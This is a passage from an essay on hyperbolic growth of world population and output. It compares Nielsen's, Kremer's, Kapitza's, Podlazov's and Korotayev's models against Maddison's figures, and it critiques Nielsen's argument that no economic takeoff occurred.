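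Nielsen's method has the opposite bias. Because the reciprocal plot shrinks errors at large sizes, his line follows the medieval figures closely and can miss later ones widely with little visible gap. In 1913 actual output was 38 percent above his curve, but on a reciprocal plot that starts in AD 1000 the gap is less than 2 percent of the height of the line. World GDP grew by about 2.1 percent a year between 1870 and 1913, while his curve grew by 1.3 percent, though Nielsen writes that there was "no unusual acceleration at any time" between 1000 and 1955. Output returned to the curve by 1950, after two world wars and the Depression.

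Nielsen left AD 1 out of his fit, and the figure for that year in the 2010 tables is 77 percent above the curve. He suggests that the gap may reflect the same peak as in population, but thinks that deciding whether the gap matters would require more data from the first millennium. The tables have no world figure between AD 1 and 1000.

The two formulas can both pass for good descriptions of the same series, although their singularities are 33 years apart. Most of that gap comes from the exponent, because at any given growth rate a quadratic hyperbola is twice as far from its singularity as a simple one. Around 1939, when both curves were growing by 3 percent a year, Nielsen's simple hyperbola had 33 years left and Korotayev's quadratic one had 67. From 1870 to 1950 the two curves stay within about a fifth of each other, and over so short a period a reader could not tell them apart on a graph.

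The two curves separate quickly further back in time. World GDP rose 46-fold from 1000 to 1950 in Maddison's tables, compared with 44-fold on Nielsen's curve and 328-fold on Korotayev's. Nielsen's simple hyperbola clearly describes those 950 years better, but it gives no value for 1973, when Korotayev's quadratic one is within about 2 percent of the actual figure. Roodman's preferred curve, which covers a still longer period, puts the singularity in 2047. The three singularity dates for world GDP span 75 years, which is a good reason to treat any one of them as a product of the chosen formula and period.

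### Nielsen's regional fits

Nielsen repeated the fits for six regions, using Maddison's figures for both GDP and population. In the table, k is the same constant as before, with GDP in billions of 1990 international dollars and population in billions of people. The other constant, a, is k multiplied by the singularity date.

| Region | GDP: years fitted | GDP: k | GDP: singularity | Population: years fitted | Population: k | Population: singularity |
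|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1000–1955 | 0.000008539 | 1972 | 1000–1950 | 0.003765 | 2056 |
| Western Europe | 1500–1900 | 0.00005112 | 1929 | 1000–1915 | 0.03749 | 2012 |
| Eastern Europe | 1000–1890 | 0.0004048 | 1915 | 1000–1935 | 0.1525 | 2003 |
| Former USSR | 1–1870 | 0.0003452 | 1897 | 1–1920 | 0.1333 | 1965 |
| Asia | 1000–1950 | 0.00001129 | 2040 | 1000–1920 | 0.004999 | 2135 |
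| Africa, first curve | 1–1820 | 0.00005030 | 2473 | 1–1840 | 0.02473 | 2343 |
| Africa, second curve | 1820–1950 | 0.0002126 | 1972 | 1840–1980 | 0.07834 | 2006 |
| Latin America, first curve | 1–1500 | 0.0002093 | 2113 | 1–1500 | 0.08242 | 2142 |
| Latin America, second curve | 1600–1870 | 0.0008224 | 1910 | 1600–1900 | 0.3371 | 1947 |

The growth rate is k times size, so a small economy needs a larger k than a big one to grow at the same rate. The values of k therefore cannot be used to rank the regions by speed. Within a single region, a larger k means faster growth at a given size. In Africa, k is 4.2 times as large for the second GDP curve as for the first, and in Latin America it is 3.9 times as large. Nielsen connects the African change, around 1820, with colonisation and the Latin American one with the Spanish conquest.

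The quality of the fits varies widely. In Western Europe the GDP curve fits the data only from 1500. Output was 42 percent above the curve in AD 1 and 48 percent below it in AD 1000, so output fell during the first millennium while the curve rose. For Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Sweden, which have the fullest records in the region, Nielsen fitted a curve from AD 1 to 1875 that passes through the first point but misses AD 1000 by 41 percent. In Asia output fell below the curve between 1820 and 1870, then followed a slightly faster hyperbola until about 1940, and rose above the original curve after 1950.

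Latin America before 1500 is the weakest case. Maddison's tables give figures for only three dates in that period, AD 1, 1000 and 1500, and Nielsen's curve has two adjustable constants, so it would fit almost any gently rising set of figures tolerably well. Nielsen himself calls this fit tentative. His second curve for the region starts in 1600 because output and population fell sharply in the century after the conquest.

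The regional curves are also hard to reconcile with the world curve. Hyperbolas with different singularity dates do not add up to another hyperbola, and their sum becomes infinite at the earliest of those dates. If each region had stayed on its own curve, the output of the former USSR, and therefore of the world, would have become infinite in 1897. World GDP could stay near a single hyperbola until 1955 only because one region after another dropped below its own curve while others, including Africa after 1820 and Asia after 1870, sped up. The world total also includes the United States, for which Nielsen gives no separate curve here. Any explanation of the world curve therefore has to account for why the total stayed near a hyperbola while the regions supplying its growth changed.

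## Why growth would speed up with size: Kremer, Kapitza, Podlazov and Korotayev

A population grows exponentially if births exceed deaths by the same number per thousand people, whatever its size. In hyperbolic growth, that number rises with population, which births and deaths alone do not explain. Nearly all the economists and physicists who have tried to explain it start from a feedback loop in which more people produce more knowledge and more knowledge keeps more people alive. They disagree about what kind of knowledge matters and whether people became richer as the population grew.

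### Kremer's derivation

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived hyperbolic growth from two assumptions, one about what limits population and one about where inventions come from. He starts with world output Y, which depends on the level of technology A, the number of people p and the amount of land T:

Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α)

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so extra workers on the same land add less and less. If α is 2/3, a value Kremer often uses, doubling the workforce raises output by 59 percent. The amount of land does not change, so T can be set to 1. Dividing by p gives income per person:

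y = A·p^(α−1)

Income per person rises with technology and falls with population. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. In the simplest version population adjusts at once, so income always equals ȳ. Solving for p then gives the only population that technology A can support at that income:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α at 2/3 the outer exponent is 3. If technology doubles, population and output both become eight times as large, and nobody is any richer. In terms of growth rates,

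growth rate of p = [1/(1−α)] × growth rate of A

The other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and that each invention improves technology by a certain percentage. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, where g stands for research productivity per person:

growth rate of A = g·p

Putting this into the previous equation gives

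growth rate of p = [g/(1−α)]·p

This is simple hyperbolic growth, with g/(1−α) as the constant k. None of the assumptions mentions a hyperbola.

The number of inventors matters because technology is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Designing a better plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million do. Simon Kuznets made the point about the number of inventors in 1960. Ester Boserup argued instead that people adopt new methods when their population outgrows the old ones. Kremer rejects this explanation because rising incomes would then have reduced the pressure to invent, but over most of history incomes and the pace of invention rose together.

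His model reworks Ronald Lee's double-exponential model, which has separate equations for population and technology. Roodman points out that holding income constant leaves a single equation for population, which restores the singularity.

A scale exponent of exactly 1 depends on the assumption that each invention improves technology by a constant percentage. If each invention adds a constant absolute amount instead, the population growth rate is proportional to p^α, so the exponent is about 2/3. If capital also enters production and land's share of output is only a tenth, the exponent is 0.9. The general idea therefore predicts that growth speeds up with size, but not that it follows a simple hyperbola.

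If income per person is constant at ȳ, world output is ȳ times population, so it should follow a simple hyperbola with the same singularity date. In Nielsen's fits, the singularity dates for output and population are 84 years apart. This version of the model cannot describe recent centuries, when income per person rose a great deal.

In Kremer's fuller version, population takes time to respond. Suppose technology is improving slowly and population growth of 0.1 percent a year is enough to cancel the gains. Population will grow that fast only if income is a little above ȳ. Later, with more people and faster invention, population has to grow by 1 percent a year to cancel the gains, which requires a higher income. Income therefore rises slowly throughout. Eventually it reaches the level at which population grows fastest, and above that level richer families have fewer children. Population can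 no longer keep up with technology, income accelerates, and the singularity never arrives. Kremer contrasts this continuous acceleration with models in which an economy either stagnates or grows steadily. He thinks such models class the inventions of the wheel, the plough and the compass as part of stagnation.

### The regression

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 intervals. For each interval he compared the average growth rate with the population at the start. If the simple model is right, the growth rate should rise in proportion to the population.

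| Intervals | Rise in growth rate per additional billion people (percentage points a year) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All 37, equal weight | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| All 37, long intervals weighted more heavily | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| The 27 since 200 BC, equal weight | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| 11 of about 200 years each, since 200 BC | 1.11 | 0.85 |

In the regression on all 37 intervals, the intercept is only 0.002 percentage points from zero, and the slope is close to von Hoerner's figure of half a percentage point per billion people. Kremer expected the steeper slope for the 200-year intervals, because growth speeds up during a long interval while he measures population only at the start. Three other sets of population estimates give slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

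Random errors in the population estimates are unlikely to have produced Kremer's result. If an estimate is too low, the growth that follows it looks too fast, so small populations would appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what Kremer found.

The fit is much worse for earlier populations. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 170 million in AD 1. On a line through zero with a slope of 0.52, that increase would take more than 46,000 years. After AD 1 the line gives growth that is too fast. A population of 170 million that followed it would become infinite in the early twelfth century, but the population in the table grew by about 0.04 percent a year in the first millennium, less than half the rate the line gives. These errors barely affect the regression because they amount to less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the large differences in growth rates all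 come from the last few centuries.

Kremer anticipated the objection that his result holds only for the industrial era, and replied that population growth averaged less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and 0.073 percent from AD 1 to 1600. In the regression that gives long intervals more weight, the link between population and its growth rate is statistically significant in every sample that ends after 4000 BC. This is good evidence that growth sped up before industrialization, though not that it did so in strict proportion to population.

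Kremer tested for a break in 1800 and found none in the full sample. When he left out the years after 1960, in which growth was no longer rising, he found one, and he thought it plausible that research productivity had gone up with the Industrial Revolution. He also estimated the scale exponent from the data, getting four values between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on the weights and on whether the sample stops in 1960. Roodman objects that Kremer's statistical method adds an independent random error to each interval, although a plague or a run of good harvests also changes the population from which later growth starts. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than his standard errors.

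The regression contains no measure of technology, so any process in which growth speeds up with population would pass the same test. So would one in which technology accelerates by itself and population merely follows. Kremer calculates that, with α at 2/3, this second process would require the growth rate of technology to rise with the cube of its level, so a doubling of technology would make it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anything like eightfold. Kremer considers it possible but contrived to suppose that the cube rule held until recently and then stopped.

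### Regions separated by rising seas

For more direct evidence, Kremer compared regions that had no contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice caps flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island nearby. If each region started with similar technology and a population in proportion to its land, the larger regions would have had more inventors. By 1500 they should have had better technology and more people per square kilometre.

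| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² predicted by Kremer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set k) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia. Tasmania lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and its people had even lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. Kremer took these cases from Jared Diamond, who presents the two islands in his Discover article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*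 as the most dramatic examples of what isolation does to a culture.

Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island makes it 1 in 120. But large regions have other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and a wider range of climates, and a theory based on any of these would predict the same order. Four or five regions are too few to separate the effect of having more inventors from the other advantages of size.

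The predicted densities are a harder test, with mixed results. Kremer's model correctly predicts almost no growth in Australia and Tasmania, but its density for the Americas is about a sixth of the estimate. To match the Old World's density, the model needs a k more than six times as large as the one in his regression. It is also so sensitive that raising k by less than 1 percent would have made the Old World's population infinite before 1500. Kremer acknowledges this sensitivity and suggests that the mismatch may come partly from an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BC, or from counting sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World despite the barrier of the Sahara.

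Widdowson, in *Can Humanity Escape the Earth?*, uses the same ranking to suggest that the size of an isolated territory sets a maximum for its population and technology, because Australia's stayed steady for thousands of years. Kremer's model has no maximum, only very slow growth. His calculation for Australia gives an increase of 10 percent over 11,500 years, which archaeologists could not distinguish from no growth.

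### Clustered invention and a divided world

Tsirel objected to the assumption that every thousand people include the same number of equally productive inventors. He argued that most inventions came from particular countries in special periods, such as ancient Greece, Song China, Renaissance Italy and England during the Industrial Revolution. Many of these countries were small, while people in huge regions of the world invented very little.

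Kremer gives part of an answer. As long as inventions spread, even slowly, a populous country need not invent more or be richer than a small one. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use techniques from all over the world, and it had the schooling and institutions to do so. Kremer also allows inventiveness to depend on income, so crowding can hold back research in a poor country. If land's share of output is a third, a larger population would invent less in total only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. He adds that differences in institutions should average out over very long periods, provided they are unrelated to population.

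This answers the objection that large countries did not always lead, but Tsirel's examples are a problem for the averaging because a handful of creative episodes in 2,500 years is a small sample. If one of them permanently raised research productivity, the world moved to a faster growth curve. Song China fits Kremer's assumption better than the other examples, since by his own table China had about a third of the world's people in 1100.

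A related objection is that humanity was too scattered to act as one pool of inventors. Von Foerster and his co-authors had assumed that it did act as one when they let growth rise with cooperation. Korotayev agrees that people in Tasmania, Hawaii and the Kalahari were not in adequate contact before 1500, and says historians had good reason to dismiss such models as "demographic adventures of physicists". But he replies that the curve describes a smaller network that contained most of the world's people.

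*Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, an earlier version of his essay, sets out the evidence for this "World System". Cereals, cattle, the plough, the wheel, bronze and later iron spread across North Africa and Eurasia. By the end of the first millennium BC, similar farming societies with cavalry, iron tools and elaborate bureaucracies formed a belt from the Atlantic to the Pacific. No bulk goods travelled the length of the belt, but ironworking could cross it in a few centuries. Tasmania, outside this belt, had some 4,000 people, too few to affect the world total.

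The spread of iron and cereals is solid evidence of contact. Korotayev also treats the hyperbolic trend itself as a sign that the world was already one system, but this argument is circular because he uses the same system to explain the trend. A world total can accelerate without any contact between its parts if some parts grow faster than others.

### Kapitza's physics of humanity

Sergey Kapitza, a Russian physicist, wanted a single law for all of human history and left the economy out of it. Kapitza (2006), in *Global Population Blow-Up and After*, a report to the Club of Rome, argues that an exchange of information among all people drives growth. They pass on what they learn, mainly through language, and so can change much faster than genes allow. He takes the strength of this interaction to be proportional to the square of world population N:

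dN/dt = N²/C

This is the simple hyperbola again, with C as 1/k. If T₁ is the singularity date, the yearly increase equals C/(T₁ − t)². To keep the increase from becoming infinite, Kapitza adds a constant τ, which he relates to the length of a human life:

dN/dt = C/[(T₁ − t)² + τ²]

Centuries before T₁ the added term makes almost no difference. Near T₁ it dominates, and after that date the yearly increase falls in a mirror image of its rise. The solution is

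N = (C/τ)·arccot[(T₁ − t)/τ]

Kapitza's best fit in 1996 had C = 186 billion, T₁ = 2007 and τ = 42 years. In this fit the yearly increase peaks at about 105 million people in 2007, when the population is just under 7 billion. The population then levels off at about 14 billion, though in the 2006 report he expected 10 to 12 billion. The percentage growth rate peaks earlier, at 1.7 percent in 1989. The actual rate had peaked at about 2.1 percent in the early 1960s, so when he published the model, its date for the peak was already wrong.

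He treats the distant past in a similar way. To avoid the plain hyperbola's handful of people billions of years ago, he adds 1/τ to the yearly increase, which amounts to at least one extra person every 42 years:

dN/dt = N²/C + 1/τ

The two terms are equal when the population is about 67,000, which he interprets as the size of a coherent group. With his constants, the population takes about 4.4 million years to grow from zero to the population explosion.

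His "demographic imperative", which the 2006 report calls the population imperative, is the claim that this inner dynamic determines growth and that resources do not. Space, migration and resources stay out of his equation, at least as a first approximation. Yet the equation has a limit built into it. One can rewrite it without the date, as

dN/dt = (C/τ²)·sin²(πN/N_max)

where N_max is πC/τ, or about 14 billion. While N is far below this maximum the right-hand side is nearly N²/C, and as N approaches the maximum it falls to zero. Golosovsky (2010), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, a comparison of the main models, calls this equation mathematically appealing but hard to justify, because it does not show why growth should peak or population stabilise. Kapitza's appeal to the length of a human life explains why changes cannot become infinitely fast. It doesn't explain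 why couples would have fewer children.

The critic A. Molchanov accused Kapitza of excessive physicalism, meaning that he imported physics into history. Kapitza was open about doing so, and his book *Paradoxes of Growth* (2020) treats humanity as "one developing system" and builds the model on the methods and images of physics. Borrowing a method does no harm if its assumptions fit the new subject, but the assumption that growth is proportional to the square of population is doubtful. A foreword to the 2006 report compares humanity to a mobile phone network, in which the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of users. But if each person exchanges ideas with only a few hundred others, however large the world's population is, the number of exchanges grows only in proportion to population, which by Kapitza's reasoning would give exponential growth. Kremer's argument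 for the square is more convincing, because a single invention can reach everyone without the inventor meeting them.

### Podlazov's life-saving technologies

Andrey Podlazov, who published his theory through the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, narrowed the knowledge that matters to "life-saving technologies". By this he meant any knowledge or skill that can prevent a death or prolong a life, whether or not it relates to production. Boiling water and storing grain would both count.

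Podlazov's account helps explain how knowledge could spread through a scattered world. People who rarely meet strangers may ignore a new style of pottery, but they have good reason to copy something that keeps their children alive. Podlazov argued that only such knowledge could travel fast enough when contact was irregular. His account also connects invention directly to the death rate, which Kapitza's equation does not.

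Golosovsky places Podlazov's work in a family of models with two linked equations. One is the logistic equation for population N, with a carrying capacity K that depends on current knowledge, and the other describes how people raise that capacity:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

dK/dt = γNK

Here r is the fastest rate at which population can grow, and γ measures how much each person adds to the growth rate of K. For most of history K rose slowly and population stayed just below it. If r is 2 percent a year and γ is half a percentage point per billion people, a population of 100 million settles at about 97.5 percent of K. Population then grows at nearly γN, the growth rate of K, and so follows a hyperbola.

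The equations also avoid the singularity. In this example, as population approaches 4 billion, γN approaches r and K begins to grow faster than population can. Population's growth rate levels off at r, so its growth changes from hyperbolic to exponential.

That explains why growth stopped accelerating but not why the growth rate fell. Life-saving knowledge, such as better medicine and hygiene, can lower the death rate only so far. Once deaths are low, growth slows only if births fall, and a theory about preventing deaths does not itself explain why they would.

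### Korotayev's surplus and literacy

Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina put income back into the model. If m is subsistence output per person and S is the surplus above it, the basic equations in Golosovsky's notation are

dN/dt = r·(S/m)·N

dS/dt = γ·N·S

The population equation is Malthusian, because a larger surplus allows faster growth. The surplus equation has Kremer's inventors in it, because the surplus grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. Dividing one equation by the other leaves a constant, r/(γm). If both quantities start from very small values, the surplus per person is therefore proportional to population:

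S = (γm/r)·N

Putting this back into the population equation gives dN/dt = γN², the simple hyperbola. World GDP is subsistence plus surplus for everyone:

GDP = mN + SN = mN + (γm/r)·N²

The last term contains the square of a simple hyperbola, which is a quadratic hyperbola. The subsistence term is much larger while population is small, so the model predicts a gradual change from simple to quadratic hyperbolic growth. This may be why Nielsen's simple curve fits better for the Middle Ages and Korotayev's quadratic one for 1973.

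The model also predicts that population and GDP should reach infinity in the same year, because one is a function of the other, but the fitted dates that Korotayev quotes are 21 years apart.

The surplus per person should also stay proportional to population. Korotayev reports that the data confirm this up to the 1970s, while Golosovsky finds that the surplus rose faster than population. Maddison's 2003 tables support Golosovsky. If subsistence is $440 a year, the value he uses, the surplus per person was $126 in 1500, $227 in 1820 and $3,651 in 1973. It grew a little more slowly than population between 1500 and 1820, but between 1820 and 1973 it became 16 times as large while population nearly quadrupled.

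Golosovsky argues that the basic equations should hold only while the surplus is small compared with subsistence, so only before about 1870, when the two were equal. He changes the population equation so that the growth rate levels off as the surplus grows, which extends the model to about 1960 without any new constants. He also notes that under the surplus equation, a surplus that drops below zero keeps falling until humanity dies out. Maddison's figure for AD 1000, $436 per person, is already below the subsistence level of $440.

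To describe the slowdown, Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina add the literate share of the population, l:

dN/dt = r·S·N·(1 − l)

dl/dt = a·S·l·(1 − l)

S is now measured in units of subsistence, and a is another constant. Literacy spreads faster when there is a larger surplus to pay for schools and more literate people to teach, and it slows down when few illiterate people remain. In the population equation, literacy slows growth through the factor 1 − l, which falls to zero and stops growth once everyone can read. When literacy rises from 20 to 80 percent, this factor falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so the surplus has to quadruple to keep the growth rate the same.

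The choice of literacy has some support, since fertility is much lower where more women are educated. The model also gives a cause for the slowdown, which Kapitza's does not. But in the model a constant population goes on inventing, so the surplus keeps growing exponentially at its highest rate. Golosovsky objects that growth in the surplus peaked in the 1960s, at about the same time as population growth.

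### Nielsen's case against the ceiling

Nielsen (2016), in *Interpretations of Hyperbolic Growth*, accepts that growth was hyperbolic but rejects both Kremer's and Korotayev's explanations. He mainly disputes Korotayev's claim that technology set a ceiling on world population throughout most of history. Korotayev says, for example, that there could not have been more than 10 million foragers worldwide. Nielsen answers that nobody has measured such a ceiling over thousands of years, and that it may always have been far above the actual population because the Earth was large and its population small. He also finds it incredible that population, technology and carrying capacity all rose hyperbolically in "perfect harmony".

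The charge of fine tuning rests on a misunderstanding of the mechanism. In a Malthusian model, births and deaths respond to income, which brings population to the ceiling without anyone having to adjust it. Kremer assumes only that technology's growth rate depends on population, and hyperbolic growth follows from that. His explanation is a feedback loop in which technology raises population and population raises technology, so it isn't circular reasoning, as Nielsen claims it is. Each half of the loop can be checked separately, just as we can check separately that hens lay eggs and that eggs become hens.

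Nielsen's demand for evidence is fair, however, and Kremer's regression does not meet it, because it includes neither the ceiling nor technology. Comparing countries gives better evidence. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested whether places with more productive land and more advanced technology had larger populations or richer ones between AD 1 and 1500. They found denser populations and no significant difference in income. The rise and fall of English wages after the Black Death supports the same conclusion. Income estimates for such early dates are weak, so the comparison between countries is not conclusive, but it is the kind of test that Nielsen says is missing.

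He cites studies of humanity's ecological footprint, according to which people exceeded the planet's capacity only recently. These studies describe the modern world, so they can't show how many people medieval farmers could have fed with wooden ploughs and no artificial fertiliser.

Nielsen replaces the ceiling with "the force of procreation", the biological processes behind births and deaths. He points out that populations in poor countries have grown fast without advanced technology of their own. But those countries used vaccines, crops and fertilisers from elsewhere, as one would expect if inventions spread. More importantly, procreation by itself gives a constant growth rate and hence an exponential curve, so something else must have made the rate rise from a few hundredths of a percent a year to 2 percent.

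Nielsen also asks whether people will stop inventing when population stops growing. In Kremer's simple research equation they will not, because the rate of technological improvement depends on the number of people, so a constant population would keep improving technology at a constant percentage rate.

The loop does not require a strict ceiling. In Korotayev's equations, population grows only when there is a surplus above subsistence. Golosovsky measures carrying capacity as the number of people total output could support at subsistence. By that measure, Maddison's figures imply room for 1 percent more people in AD 1, 29 percent more in 1500 and 52 percent more in 1820. These percentages depend heavily on the assumed subsistence level, but they show that population can respond to technology without pressing against a limit.

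The models thus agree on hyperbolic population growth while making quite different assumptions about income per person:

| Model | Income per person | What follows for world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer, simple version | Constant, because population adjusts at once | Simple hyperbola with the same singularity date as population |
| Kremer, full version | Rises slowly at first, then faster when population growth cannot keep up | Grows faster than population, with no singularity in population |
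| Kapitza | Does not appear in the equation | No prediction |
| Podlazov | Not essential, since life-saving knowledge can raise population whether or not people get richer | No prediction from life-saving knowledge alone |
| Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina | Subsistence plus a surplus that grows in proportion to population | Close to a simple hyperbola at first, then to a quadratic one |

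## The argument that no takeoff happened

Most researchers who fit hyperbolas to population or output want to explain the curve. Nielsen also uses it to reject the standard account of economic history. He reasons that if world output followed one hyperbola from AD 1000 to 1955, it never stagnated or took off, and Galor's unified growth theory explains events that did not happen.

### The steps of the argument

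Nielsen looks for takeoffs in the output of the world and of six regions. His reasoning has five steps:

1. On a reciprocal plot, hyperbolic growth is a falling straight line, so a takeoff would bend the line sharply downward.
2. The bend has to mark a change from stagnation to growth. A change from one growth path to a faster one does not count.
3. It has to come when Galor says it came, around 1750 in developed regions and around 1900 in less developed ones.
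4. The plots contain no such bend.
5. So there was no takeoff and no Malthusian trap to escape from, and the Industrial Revolution did not change the path of growth.

A takeoff looks easy to test for. Galor has called the escape from the trap "stunning", so Nielsen expects an unmistakable mark in the data, and Maddison's tables have no large gaps around 1750 or 1900. Galor (2026) still says, in *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations*, that the transition may appear dramatic and sudden, and that it was. Every row of Nielsen's table of results has a cross in the takeoff column, meaning no takeoff. He repeats the table in his book *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017).

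One part of Nielsen's case, his criticism of how economists draw their graphs, is correct. In *Unified Growth Theory: A puzzling collection of myths based on hyperbolic illusions* (2013), he objects that Galor picks about four dates from Maddison's series and joins them with straight lines on ordinary axes. Any hyperbola drawn this way acquires corners. For example, joining four points from Nielsen's own smooth curve for world GDP, at 1000, 1500, 1820 and 1950, gives a line that climbs by 1.6 billion dollars a year between 1500 and 1820 and by 35 billion a year afterwards. The line turns abruptly in 1820, though the curve has no abrupt change there.

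Nielsen published most of these papers in 2016 and 2017 with KSP Journals, a publisher in Istanbul whose titles include the *Turkish Economic Review*. An earlier paper appeared in *Applied Mathematics* in 2014. Neither Galor nor any other economist appears to have published a reply. The economics index IDEAS lists three works that cite Nielsen's paper on takeoffs, all by Nielsen. Galor's 2026 paper does not cite him. The objections below therefore come from checking Nielsen's argument against his own constants and Maddison's figures.

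### How large the gaps are

A reciprocal plot would reveal a large and abrupt takeoff. Suppose world GDP had grown by 0.15 percent a year from 1000 to 1750 and 1.5 percent a year after that. By 1820 output would have been 2.6 times what the old rate would have produced, and the 1820 point would lie below the old path by 18 percent of the plot's height. Maddison's figures show nothing like this. Nielsen can therefore rule out a tenfold jump in the growth rate of world output around 1750.

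A slower or later takeoff is much harder to see, because the reciprocal of a large number is small. Nielsen's constants for world GDP, a = 0.01684 and k = 0.000008539, show by how much. For 1700 the formula gives

1/(0.01684 − 0.000008539 × 1700) = 1/0.002324 = 430 billion dollars

Maddison's figure is 371 billion, 14 percent below the fitted value. Its reciprocal is 0.002695, which is 0.00037 above the fitted line. The line starts at 0.0083 in AD 1000, so the gap is 4.5 percent of the plot's height.

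For 1913 the formula gives

1/(0.01684 − 0.000008539 × 1913) = 1/0.000505 = 1,981 billion dollars

Maddison's 2003 tables give 2,732 billion for 1913, which is 38 percent higher than the line implies. The reciprocal is 0.000366, so the point lies only 0.00014 below the line, or 1.7 percent of the plot's height. On a plot 20 centimetres tall, the 14 percent gap in 1700 would measure 9 millimetres and the 38 percent gap in 1913 would measure 3 millimetres.

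| Year | Maddison's 2003 tables (billions of 1990 international dollars) | Nielsen's curve | Output compared with the curve | Gap on the plot (percent of its height in AD 1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 117 | 120 | 3% below | 3.0 |
| 1500 | 248 | 248 | equal | 0 |
| 1600 | 331 | 315 | 5% above | 1.9 |
| 1700 | 371 | 430 | 14% below | 4.5 |
| 1820 | 695 | 770 | 10% below | 1.7 |
| 1870 | 1,113 | 1,147 | 3% below | 0.3 |
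| 1913 | 2,732 | 1,981 | 38% above | 1.7 |
| 1950 | 5,330 | 5,292 | 1% above | less than 0.1 |

The gaps in 1820 and 1913 look the same size on the plot, although the 1820 gap is 10 percent of output and the 1913 gap is 38 percent. The plot also leaves very little room below the line in the years when a takeoff should appear. By 1913 the line is only 6 percent of the plot's height above the axis, where infinite output would lie. Nielsen enlarges the later part of several plots, which helps, but mainly to show where growth fell behind the curve.

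Nielsen's other fit for world GDP, in his paper on growth rates, has a bigger problem. It uses the 2001 edition of Maddison's figures, which Galor had also used, and has parameters a = 0.01716 and k = 0.000008671. The curve stays within about 10 percent of the figures from 1000 to 1870. But Maddison's *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* (2001) gives 2,705 billion dollars for 1913, which is 55 percent above the curve, and 5,336 billion for 1950, about a third above it. Nielsen writes of this fit that the Industrial Revolution "did nothing to change the growth trajectory". On a reciprocal plot, the 55 percent gap in 1913 takes up 2.4 percent of the height.

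### Growth rates and logarithmic plots

Comparing growth rates avoids the problem of scale. The table uses Maddison's 2003 figures and Nielsen's first curve.

| Period | World GDP growth (percent a year) | Growth on Nielsen's curve (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 1500–1600 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 1600–1700 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
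| 1870–1913 | 2.11 | 1.28 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.82 | 2.69 |

The curve fits well up to 1870, except in the seventeenth century, when China's output fell from 96 to 83 billion dollars. The match between 1700 and 1870 is evidence for Nielsen, because the standard account places the first takeoff in those years. But from 1870 to 1913, world output grew about two thirds faster than the curve. These four decades do not fit Galor's dates very well either, since they begin more than a century after 1750 and are mostly over by 1900.

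Nielsen also plots growth rates, which he estimates by interpolating between Maddison's dates, and concludes that the growth rate of world GDP always rose, but in the table it falls twice. He also argues that a rate which always rises cannot contain a "sudden spurt", but a growth rate could rise from 0.10 to 0.15 percent over eight centuries and then to 2 percent in fifty years without ever falling. A close match to the hyperbola in the decades concerned would exclude a spurt, but the match is poor between 1870 and 1913.

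In response to this distortion, Nielsen says he also judges his fits on graphs with a logarithmic scale, which magnify small values less. This is a fair but partial answer. If the scale runs from 100 to 10,000 billion dollars, the gap in 1913 takes up 7 percent of the height and the gap in 1700 about 3 percent, so the larger gap looks larger. The curve still looks close to the data on such a graph because output rose 46-fold between 1000 and 1950, while none of the gaps exceeds 38 percent.

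But a hyperbola bends upward on a logarithmic scale, so the reader has to judge by eye whether the data bend slightly more than the curve does. In his main analysis, he gives the percentage gap at a few early dates, such as AD 1, but doesn't test statistically whether two curves fit better than one. A graph that covers a thousand years can show that the overall shape is hyperbolic, but it is poorly suited to determining what happened within a particular fifty years.

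Whether the plot bends also depends on whose figures are used. Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) plots world population the same way from another set of estimates and finds that the line becomes about four times steeper around 1693. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines several sets of early data, some of them archaeological, and finds very little support for hyperbolic growth. Some of the smoothness in Maddison's series comes from his own assumptions. In the OECD Development Centre volume that introduced the figures, he explains that he assumed income per person in Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden grew by 0.17 percent a year from 1500 to 1820. Nielsen counts Denmark and Sweden among the four Western European countries with the most complete records.

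### Breaks in the regional curves

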